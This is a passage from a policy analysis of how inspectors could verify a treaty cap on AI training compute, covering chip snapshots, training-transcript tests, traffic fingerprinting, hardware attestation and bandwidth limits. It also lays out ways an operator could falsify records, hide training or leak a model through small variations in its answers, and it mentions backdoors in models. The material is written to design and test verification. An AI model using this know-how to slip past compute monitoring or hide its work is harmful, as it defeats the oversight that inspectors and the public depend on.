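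Energy is most useful for checking chips that an operator declares idle. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts. If H100s were similar, Tarnfield's 500 idle chips would use 23–35 megawatt-hours in a month, compared with about 252 if they were training the new model. A smaller hidden job could still go undetected. On the A100 figures, uncertainty about the overhead leaves room for 0.26 machines' worth of the operations that use the least energy, or about 0.05 if the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model workloads.

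Training falsely declared as chatbot work could pass all of these checks, because inference could plausibly use the same amount of energy. To expose it, inspectors would need evidence of what the chips had calculated.

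## Designs for records that inspectors could check

Evidence of what a chip calculated must be hard to fabricate, and collecting it must not reveal the operator's models. Most designs meet both requirements with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a model's parameters from their hash. Tarnfield can hand over a hash of its model today without revealing the model, but it cannot substitute a different one later.

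### From a chip's memory to an inspection

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds and updates part of the parameters, called a shard. In Shavit's 2023 design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments, so that the operator could not prepare for them. At each pause, the firmware would copy the shard to the operator's own storage and compute a hash of it. It would then either keep the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that inspectors trust.

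Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. At that rate, Tarnfield's 500 chips would produce about 1,500 hashes during their thirty-day run.

A shard alone doesn't show how it was produced, so Tarnfield would also keep a training transcript containing the code and settings, the training data in the exact order of use, and complete checkpoints saved along the way. For each hash, the company must name the transcript that accounts for it. Inspectors can then restart training from one checkpoint, run the declared data for a short segment, and compare the result with the next checkpoint and the snapshot. Each checkpoint must include the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. A checkpoint of Tarnfield's model would take up about 240 gigabytes with 32-bit numbers, so 30 daily checkpoints would take up about 7.2 terabytes.

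Inspectors might accept hashes sent over a network by an ordinary company. A state with unlimited physical access to its chips could probably defeat the chips' protections, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. Inspectors would therefore pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. They could do this on site or have the chips brought to a neutral location.

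The number of chips to inspect in each period is

**chips = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)**

where *p* is the desired chance of detection and *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the forbidden run. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s that inspectors visit every thirty days. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, 386 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and about 95% of them would have stored a snapshot. This makes *q* about 0.37%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need to examine about 630 chips a month, or 7,600 a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the cluster would need about eight inspectors.

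Finishing quickly would not help the operator avoid detection. All 100,000 chips together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, but they would leave more than 1,100 snapshots across the cluster, and the same inspection would almost certainly find one.

Shavit counts only snapshots taken after a run has crossed the limit, so the formula applies to a run that goes on to twice the limit. Under the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, snapshots would become incriminating much sooner, because any unapproved run above 10²² FLOP is a violation. But enforcing the cap worldwide would take more inspectors. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth as large, so catching it would take about 2,300.

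Several problems with the design remain unsolved. The firmware has to know which region of memory holds the parameters. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way to recognise such work, so some chips would have to be exempt for now. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Inference is easier to check, because every snapshot from Tarnfield's 1,200 chatbot chips should match the model the company declares it is serving.

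### Tests for a false transcript

An operator could write a transcript for a permitted run that never took place. It might also present a partly trained model as a fresh start, to make one long run look like several short ones. Shavit would require developers to generate the starting parameters from a short seed, using a public formula that inspectors can repeat. This would help inspectors detect divided runs, for which the draft treaties have no clear rule. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, however, so inspectors would also need the transcript of that model's earlier training.

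Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for such transcripts. They use "proof of training data" to mean any procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector which data produced a model. In their version, the seed comes from a hash of the dataset and determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single training example would scramble the whole order, so a developer could not easily design a dataset afterwards to fit a finished model.

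The test from Choi and colleagues that needs the least compute relies on the fact that, for a while, a model predicts text it has just seen better than similar text it has not seen. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's advantage on the text from each segment between checkpoints was greatest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. An inspector can therefore run each checkpoint on a small sample of its declared data and check whether the advantage appears where expected. Checking 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, which would be about 4,700 chip-hours for Tarnfield's run.

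| False record | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | The parameters jumped at the join, and the later model showed no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints between real ones | The memory test exposed them |
| Undeclared extra training data | The memory test missed it, but the parameters changed unusually much and re-running the segment exposed it |
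| Less training than declared | The memory test distinguished honest segments from ones that skipped as little as 5% of the data |

The last two rows matter most for a compute cap. Training on extra data uses compute that isn't reported, and overstating the training frees chips for other work. If Tarnfield declared 360,000 chip-hours for its new model but did only half the training, it would have 180,000 chip-hours to spare, and its total would still match the register.

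Choi and colleagues do not claim that their tests are foolproof. The tests can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct changes to the parameters. These gaps are serious for anyone looking for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour planted in the model), but it would be hard to use them to hide a run large enough to break the cap. The tests also do not cover reinforcement learning, because its data does not exist until the model produces it. This is a larger gap for the draft treaties, because they count reinforcement learning as training.

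The tests by Choi and colleagues build on proof of learning, a 2021 method that re-ran selected segments of a transcript. Other researchers soon found ways to fool that method, but Choi and colleagues report that their own tests catch every attack then known. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) still found that transcript checks required too much computation for large language models and were too weak against backdoors. They instead check each training step as it happens, re-running it for only the last layers of the model, which takes about a third as long as the step itself. This worked on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters when at least a tenth of a batch of data was poisoned. To check every step this way, inspectors would need about a third as much computing power as the operators they check.

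### Making calculations repeat exactly

In 2023, inspectors could not expect to get exactly the same parameters by repeating a training run. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the differences grow as training continues. Inspectors had to accept any result that was close enough, which left room for small falsehoods and arguments over how close was close enough.

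Exact repetition has since become possible in several settings. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step bit for bit on different hardware, including Nvidia chips and Apple computers. They fixed the order of additions, the random numbers and the sequence of data, which made the calculations slower. A single device can repeat a step that originally ran on a whole cluster. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) exactly repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

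For inference, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an early method that gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but cut throughput by about 61.5%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact repetition with ordinary software and no special settings, provided the chip model, software versions, number format and division of the model among chips stay the same. The outputs of some models that use integer formats still varied. Work has also begun on reinforcement learning, including the system in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026).

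These results make re-running much more credible than it was when Shavit proposed it, though the training experiments used smaller models than Tarnfield's. Inspectors will need the same chips and software as every operator they check, unless operators accept slower methods like those of Donaghy and colleagues.

### How many segments to re-run

Inspectors cannot repeat everything, because they would need as much computing power as all the operators combined. If they choose segments at random, the chance of hitting at least one that belongs to a hidden run is

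**1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ**

where *f* is the hidden run's share of all the work and *n* is the number of segments they re-run.

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. That is about 0.03% of the 876 million chip-hours that a cluster of 100,000 H100s has in a year. If a segment is one hour of one chip's time, inspectors would have to re-run about 9,300 randomly chosen segments for a 95% chance of including at least one from that training run.

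| H100s in the cluster | Share of a year's work in one run at the cap | Segments for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Tarnfield) | 1.6% | 186 |
| 10,000 | 0.32% | 930 |
| 100,000 | 0.032% | 9,300 |
| 300,000 | 0.011% | 28,000 |

A less efficient run is easier to find because it takes up more of the chips' time. For a run using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, checking 3,700 segments would be enough for the 100,000-chip cluster. Inspectors could also spread the 9,300 segments over the year, checking about 780 a month. This would cost no more, and they would usually learn of a violation much sooner.

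The amount of computing needed depends on whether inspectors can repeat one chip's work separately. If they can, the checks take 9,300 chip-hours, about what a single chip provides in a year. If each segment belongs to a job on 500 chips and they have to repeat an hour of the whole job, the checks take 4.7 million chip-hours, or 0.5% of the cluster's annual capacity. Either would be inexpensive compared with the cluster itself, but loading the right data and software 9,300 times would be a lot of work.

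The formula assumes that a false segment always fails the check and an honest one never does. On average, 9,300 checks would hit the hidden run only three times. If one honest segment in a thousand failed because of a faulty chip or a missing file, inspectors would also have about nine false alarms to investigate. These false alarms are a strong reason to want exact repetition.

Inspectors could reduce the number of checks they need by concentrating on suspicious work. Suppose a signal identifies the most suspicious tenth of the segments, and inspectors take half their sample from that tenth and half from the whole cluster. If the hidden run lies entirely within the suspicious tenth, they need only about 1,700 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. If it lies entirely outside, they need about 18,700, twice as many as with purely random sampling.

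Xia and colleagues found a similar trade-off in experiments on fine-tuning. The operator seals its records by committing to their hashes before inspectors choose which steps to check. Inspectors favour steps where the reported prediction error or the size of the parameter update looks unusual. In 200-step runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, this approach flagged 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In timing tests on a smaller model, targeting cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the signals missed the skipped updates.

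Those savings are a best case, because the researchers set the number of checks knowing where the false steps were. The signals also came from the operator's own reports, and sealing a report prevents later changes but doesn't make it true. An independent signal, such as the electrical current studied in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), would be harder to manipulate. Even then, a covert adversary would try to look ordinary, so a treaty should keep a large random sample and add targeted checks to it.

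### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without relying on the AI chips. A device on every outside connection would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to inspectors. Inspectors could later pick any hash and demand the original data, which the operator would supply to a secure facility. The facility would re-run the declared model to check whether it gave the same answers.

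The design uses no processor that both sides must trust. Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre so that each side receives its own copy. The operator can confirm that inspectors receive only hashes, and inspectors can confirm that the hashes are correct. To remove places where an operator could hide messages, the device overwrites unused or freely chosen parts of the data packets with random numbers that the two sides generate together, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.

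The system is meant to make the results of hidden training hard to take out of the building, but it would not directly stop or reveal the training itself. If Tarnfield secretly trained a better model and used it to answer customers, its answers would not match those inspectors got by re-running the same requests on the declared chatbot. However, a run above the cap breaks the treaty even if the model never leaves the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe additional taps on the connections between chips, which could capture data from the calculations themselves.

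Some information could still leak out through small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leak would be about 0.1 bits per token if re-running is not exact. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, Tarnfield's 1,200 chatbot chips would need about 15 days to leak its 20-billion-parameter model. Exact re-running would largely prevent this leak.

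Nobody has tested the complete device. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built similar filters that work at that speed, so the gap is probably due more to the simulation than to the design. Inspectors must also be sure that the site has no other physical means of communication, including radio or signals over the power lines, which is the harder requirement.

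### Statements signed by hardware

Inspectors could also check records produced by the chips themselves. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that, at least in theory, the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software running inside it, a process called attestation. For a treaty, that software could be an approved program that counts training operations and reports only whether a run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, without revealing anything else about the model.

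In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described these protections as limited to single AI chips, which ruled out using them for large training runs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer system that also encrypts the links between several chips. Its attestation covers the software loaded at launch, so a signature would show that the counting program had started on genuine hardware, but inspectors would still have to trust the program to count correctly. For older chips, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) suggests having a protected ordinary processor keep the records and repeat a random part of the work that unprotected AI chips do.

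According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon sell protected computing, but neither offers it through its main service for running AI models.

Rival states would need much stronger assurance than a cloud customer. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on adding a separate security processor to AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect commercial designs to fall short. They suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor. Both processors would be attached to every chip, which would lock if their outputs differed. International staff would watch production and take apart perhaps one in a thousand finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that this testing would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The same formula gives only a 32% chance of catching a batch of 386, the number of chips that could reach the cap in thirty days, so production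 tests alone would not be enough.

### Correct records and complete records

If inspectors re-run a sample of Tarnfield's declared jobs and every result matches, they can be fairly confident that the company did the work it declared, but it may have done other work too. The chips might have finished the declared jobs early and trained another model in the remaining time. Checking more declared jobs would not reveal this, because the hidden job is not on the company's list.

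To find undeclared work, inspectors must sample the chips' time and have evidence of what each chip held in memory at the sampled moment. Snapshots provide this evidence because they capture the memory regardless of what the operator declared. A shard that matches no transcript would be suspicious even if inspectors could not identify its source. Without such evidence, the 9,300 checks would test only the operator's account of each chip-hour, and a convincing false account could pass.

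*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes another approach, "compute accounting". Inspectors verify what the chips did and then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. This requires them to confirm how long each job takes as well as what it produced. Reaching the cap takes at least 140,000 H100-hours. Tarnfield has 1.44 million in thirty days, so inspectors would have to account for just over 90% of those hours to rule out such a run within that month. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the share would be 99.8%. Idle time from spare chips and breakdowns could easily exceed the remaining 0.2%, so the operator would also have to prove that idle chips were really idle.

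The designs depend on different things going right:

| Design | Chip security | Repeatable computation | Data the operator keeps | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and transcripts (Shavit) | Firmware resists tampering, or tampering leaves traces | A close match is enough | Shards, checkpoints, code and ordered data | All registered chips that run the firmware |
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | No special features | A close match is enough | Checkpoints, code and ordered data | Declared training runs |
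| Traffic fingerprints (Cankaya and colleagues) | No trust in AI chips, but close physical monitoring of the site | Exact match needed to close the main leak | All content that crossed the boundary | Everything that leaves through monitored links |
| Hardware-signed statements | Keys and isolation withstand a state's attacks | Not needed for the signature | Signed records | Jobs that run in protected mode |

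Combining the designs could make up for some of these weaknesses. For example, snapshots could reveal undeclared work inside a cluster, and traffic fingerprints could make the results of that work harder to use. But none of the four designs covers chips that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner.

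### Keeping models and conversations secret

Re-running a job requires the model, code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that inspectors may see all of this and will keep it confidential, but few states would accept that assumption about a rival.

Shavit proposes a neutral cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The operator first gives only the hashes of its transcript to inspectors, who choose which segments to test. The operator then loads the files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the segments and reports only "passed" or "failed". Inspectors can also use the cluster to measure the total training compute or test the finished model. If the two sides cannot agree on a third party to run the cluster, they could oversee it jointly. They might need a separate cluster for each type of chip.

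Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Building it may be harder than any of the calculations it would perform. The operator must believe that the cluster cannot leak the operator's files, and the inspectors must believe that it cannot report a false pass.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could in principle show inspectors that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of cryptographic proof of training. The method is currently far too slow for this purpose. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small image model.

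Liang and colleagues avoid that overhead by proving how well the finished model performs instead. The developer commits to the model's parameters, the inspector then chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's performance on it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Such a proof could support a rule about what models can do, but it does not show how much compute went into training, so it cannot be used to enforce a cap.

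To show that its chatbot chips were really serving a chatbot, Tarnfield would have to keep customers' prompts and the chatbot's answers for as long as inspectors might ask about them. The neutral cluster would prevent inspectors from reading these conversations, but Tarnfield would still be storing records that it might otherwise delete. If it had promised customers to erase conversations after thirty days, it could not answer a challenge about an older one. A treaty would therefore need to set a short deadline for challenges or require companies to keep private conversations for longer than their customers expect.

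## Where inference and fine-tuning end and restricted training begins

Accurate records are useful only if the treaty defines which recorded work counts as training. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, from pre-training to self-play. Writing better prompts for a finished model doesn't change its parameters, so it falls outside the definition. If a chatbot adjusted its own parameters after each conversation, that would count as training even while the chatbot was serving customers.

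Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, even if its developer is still partway through pre-training. Without this rule, an operator could download DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and continue its pre-training with the 10²⁴ FLOP that the general cap allows. The resulting model would have used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, four times the limit for a new model. The post-training cap limits each further run to 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train the original.

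### Six kinds of work

The table follows the draft where the draft is clear. Elsewhere, it gives the rule that seems to count the most training without prohibiting ordinary business.

| Work | Do parameters change? | Compute that should count | Should runs be added together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a chatbot | No | None | No |
| A small fine-tune | Yes | The fine-tuning job | Yes, with earlier jobs on the same copy |
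| Many successive fine-tunes | Yes, each time | Every job since the agreement began | Yes, along each model's line of descent |
| Reinforcement learning | Only in the training steps | Training steps, rollouts and scoring | Yes, all rounds on the same model |
| Generating synthetic data | Not until a model trains on it | The writing, charged to the model that trains on it | Yes, with that model's other training |
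| Distillation | The new model's do, the old model's do not | The new model's training and the old model's answers | Yes, under the lower post-training cap |

A small fine-tune would rarely come near a limit. Training Tarnfield's 20-billion-parameter model on a client's archive of 100 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/800 of the monitored threshold. Many developers fine-tune by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The extra parameters become part of the model, so the definition seems to cover this method too.

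#### Successive fine-tunes

Small jobs can together exceed the post-training cap. If Tarnfield ran a 9 × 10²¹ FLOP job on the same model every week, no single job would need approval, but the year's total would be 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times the cap.

Developers already train the same base model more than once for ordinary commercial reasons. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, produced one of its models by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on a base it had already used, according to its *Introducing Composer 1.5*. It later built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

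The compute counted for a model should follow its line of descent. Adding up everything that anyone has trained on a popular base model would be too strict. If Tarnfield made forty versions for forty clients, none of them would contain the training it gave the others. Composer 2.5's total would include the work on Composer 2 if it continued from that model, but not if it started afresh from Kimi K2.5. The total for a model made by merging several separately trained copies would include the compute of all of them.

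*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a stricter rule, with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. It counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, so a fine-tuned model's total includes all of its base model's compute. This rule would not work with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because any fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3 would start at three times the limit. Even the 100-million-token job would be illegal. A treaty with a low cap could instead set every older model's count to zero when it took effect, then apply the 10²³ cap to the sum of all later training in each line of descent.

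#### Reinforcement learning

Writing rollouts, the trial answers used in reinforcement learning, is the same operation as answering customers. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), which reports experiments on a 124-million-parameter model, counts two operations per parameter for each token the model writes and six for each token it trains on. If the developer trains on a fraction *f* of the tokens, then

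**share of compute spent on rollouts = 2 ÷ (2 + 6*f*)**

Rollouts account for 25% of the compute if the developer trains on every token, 77% if it trains on a tenth of them and 87% if it trains on a twentieth. Excluding rollouts could therefore leave most of the compute uncounted. It would also reward developers for generating many more rollouts and training on only the best. Dean and Larsen's proposal to log rollouts as inference would weaken a cap, though it may suit a ledger of how companies use their chips.

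Scoring the rollouts also takes compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes setting aside 32 chips to run a judging model throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. The report includes these chips in the training total as a separate block of hardware.

The case is harder if Tarnfield trains a model on its customers' past conversations with its chatbot. The chatbot's chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation, which is more than the cap. Aguirre's rule would seem to count this work, because different answers would have produced a different model. But the company would have served those customers anyway, and counting the work could stop it from learning anything from them. The treaty could count only the compute used to generate text for training. That seems fairer, but the total would depend on the operator's intentions,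 which inspectors cannot measure.

#### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data has a longer delay between generating the text and training on it, and the draft seems not to count the compute used to generate it. Counting that compute toward whichever model later trains on the text would fix this. Aguirre counts data preparation in the same way, but leaves out discarded trial models.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, usually by training it on the existing model's answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation separates a model's capabilities from the training run that first produced them. If Tarnfield's planned model were distilled from DeepSeek-V3, the draft would count only the new model's own training, 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Aguirre would add the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, for a total of about 3.5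 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training one model to imitate another can take very little compute. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, training a 20-billion-parameter model on all of them would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of the monitored threshold.

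The treaty could count training a model mainly on an older model's outputs as post-training of the older model, which would bring it under the 10²³ cap. Tarnfield's planned run would then be too large if it relied mainly on DeepSeek-V3's answers. Inspectors would not need to know how much compute the older model took, which its owner may never have published. But they would have to decide how much text from an older model is too much, and find out where the training text came from. A model's behaviour is weak evidence of what it was trained on. Andon Labs found that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

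### How much compute falls outside pre-training

Heim and Koessler could reasonably leave fine-tuning out of a threshold in 2024, when it took little compute. Post-training now takes a lot of compute for some models, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes it as only moderately compute-intensive. Cursor used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training its base model.

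*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% as the models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. The experiment used small models and was based on chess, so the percentages may not apply to large language models. The increase with scale is more relevant to a treaty, because it suggests that counting only pre-training would miss a larger share of the total as models grow.

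The draft's caps do not fit such a division well. At those shares, a developer that used 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training would want another 2.5 to 3.9 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning. If the post-training cap applies to new models, as the wording suggests, the developer would have to split that work into three or four runs. The draft might permit this, because it has no rule for adding the runs together. With such a rule, reinforcement learning could take at most 9% of the total. Drafters would need to decide whether they wanted that result, since they chose the lower post-training cap with older models in mind.

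Research and development also uses a great deal of compute before the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs may account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments often use chips less efficiently. A cap on each run would still leave much of this research unrestricted, because many experiments are small.

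*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of about four units of compute for inference to one for training, and predicts that inference's share will grow. At that ratio, inspectors would spend most of their effort confirming that work was not training.

Developers can also get better results from a model that took less compute to train by using more inference, for example by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes heavy use of inference. These numbers are illustrative, but many capable models fall below the higher thresholds in current law. Anthropic's chief science officer said in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026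 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that inference scaling could break the training-compute threshold approach. The main reassurance at the time was that many techniques stopped helping after a certain amount of extra inference. That reassurance is now weaker, because Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that some models keep improving even when a single task uses far more compute than their training did.

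Training limits still have some effect. Epoch AI finds that extra inference is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough attempts. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model tasks it could not have done with any amount of inference. Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for pre-training and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. The treaty's separate limit on post-training could serve a similar purpose.

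### Hardware limits that allow serving but hinder training

Inspectors may not be able to tell from outside whether a chip is generating rollouts for training or serving customers. A treaty could make training physically slow instead of trying to classify the work. When many servers train one model together, they must repeatedly exchange updates to its parameters, while a server running a chatbot mainly receives and sends text.

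Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The design requires only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers a stricter limit of 100 kilobytes per second for each rack of about 100 H100-equivalents. Google's reported traffic implies that such a rack needs only about 20 kilobytes of incoming text per second.

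One full update for Tarnfield's planned model would be about 40 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers. A fast connection between racks, at about 400 gigabytes per second, could send it in a tenth of a second. At 100 megabytes per second, it would take nearly seven minutes, and at 100 kilobytes per second, 4.6 days. Training a large model takes at least 10,000 updates, and sending that many at 100 kilobytes per second would take about 127 years.

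This barrier does not hinder training that fits inside one group. The next table shows how long a group would need to reach the draft's thresholds with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

| H100s in a group | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 128 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 7.5 months |

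Groups of 128 chips would obstruct frontier training, but they are too large to enforce the draft's caps. Groups of eight would be more effective, but their owners could not serve some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which need 671 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each, and eight H100s have 640.

Slow connections would also restrict services that send images or video. Approved training couldn't run over such connections, so Tarnfield would have to keep its 800 training chips in a separate area and could no longer move chips between jobs within a day. Loading DeepSeek-V3 at 100 kilobytes per second would take 78 days, so Clymer would provide a fast channel that carries only approved models.

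#### Clearing memory and accounting for work

Periodic memory clearing would delete any partly trained model hidden on a server. In Clymer's version, inspectors have the chips fill their memory with data that is slow to generate, then ask a random sample of chips for parts of that data. A chip can return the data quickly only if it has stored it. Afterwards, the operator reloads the approved model.

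To be effective, the clearing would have to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory and happen every few minutes. Clymer thinks this may be impractical, partly because inspectors cannot be sure how much memory the hardware contains. Clearing memory this often would also interrupt service. If DeepSeek-V3 loaded at 10 gigabytes per second, reloading it every five minutes would take more than a fifth of the server's time. The server would lose its stored work on conversations in progress and have to repeat it.

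Clymer's other main option is a version of compute accounting, in which inspectors account for more than 95% of a server's computation or memory. Proof that the declared model and its requests fill the memory would help rule out training, which needs much more memory per parameter than serving does. An operator would have to keep its chips busy with checkable work or prove that they were idle, which could be costly if few people use its chatbot at night.

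The 95% figure is meant to slow training substantially, but it would not by itself enforce the draft's caps. In thirty days at 40% utilisation, the remaining 5% of Tarnfield's chips could perform about 10²³ FLOP, ten times the monitored threshold, and the remaining 5% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform five times the FLOP allowed by the general cap.

When Clymer first published the analysis, nobody was known to have demonstrated a system that met these targets. Clymer later added that re-running outputs and accounting for memory were probably workable, and expected prototypes within months. Clymer guesses that any single measure, if strict enough, would hold back training for at least a year, unless AI systems sped up the research needed to get around it.

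#### Training that needs less communication

All of these measures depend on limiting what servers can send one another or store. But Clymer estimates that one existing family of distributed training methods cuts communication at least a thousandfold. At 100 kilobytes per second, that would reduce the 127 years in the earlier example to less than seven weeks.

Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because so much of it is inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that it also requires fewer parameter updates between devices. Clymer concludes that bandwidth limits alone might hardly slow reinforcement learning, and sees no fundamental reason why training must always involve more communication than inference.

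To preserve the difference between serving and training, Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research into distributed training methods that would allow development outside monitored facilities, and into methods designed to evade the thresholds. These restrictions could slow new discoveries but would not remove methods already published. Bandwidth limits are therefore more useful as a temporary measure while engineers develop stronger checks than as a permanent boundary.

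### Research done by inference

A model could also help its owner build more capable AI without its own parameters changing. Suppose Tarnfield used its chatbot chips to run a model that designed better training methods. This would be inference, so it would not count towards the cap, but a later training run using those methods could produce a more capable model with the same compute.

If models can do a substantial part of AI development, a cap on training alone is incomplete, as Scher and colleagues accept. Controls on inference would be harder to enforce. The researchers think it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous research.

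The draft's research ban would apply to this work in principle, but many of its verification methods rely on monitoring people. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Interviews and job records would reveal little about a project in which a model did most of the research. Inspectors would need some access to the model's instructions and answers, which would intrude much further on customers' privacy than counting training operations. Many AI companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that screening is or whether it would remain reliable as models improve.

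*Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and a treaty has to plan for such a state.

Aguirre would add a limit on inference speed, so that inspectors would not have to judge what a model was working on. The limit would be 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a single AI system, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. It would restrain very large research projects, but Tarnfield's 1,200 chatbot chips could reach only about 1.2% of it.

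## Experiments on telling training from inference by measurement

Inspectors enforcing a treaty that restricts training but leaves most inference free need evidence of which one a chip is doing. In 2026 several researchers looked for it in physical measurements, such as a chip's temperature or the current in its power cable. Such measurements could alert inspectors within seconds, whereas re-running declared work checks it only afterwards.

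### What training looks like from outside

Training repeats a cycle of three steps, and inference has only the first. In the forward pass, the model processes some text. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to adjust each parameter. In the optimiser update, the chip changes the parameters.

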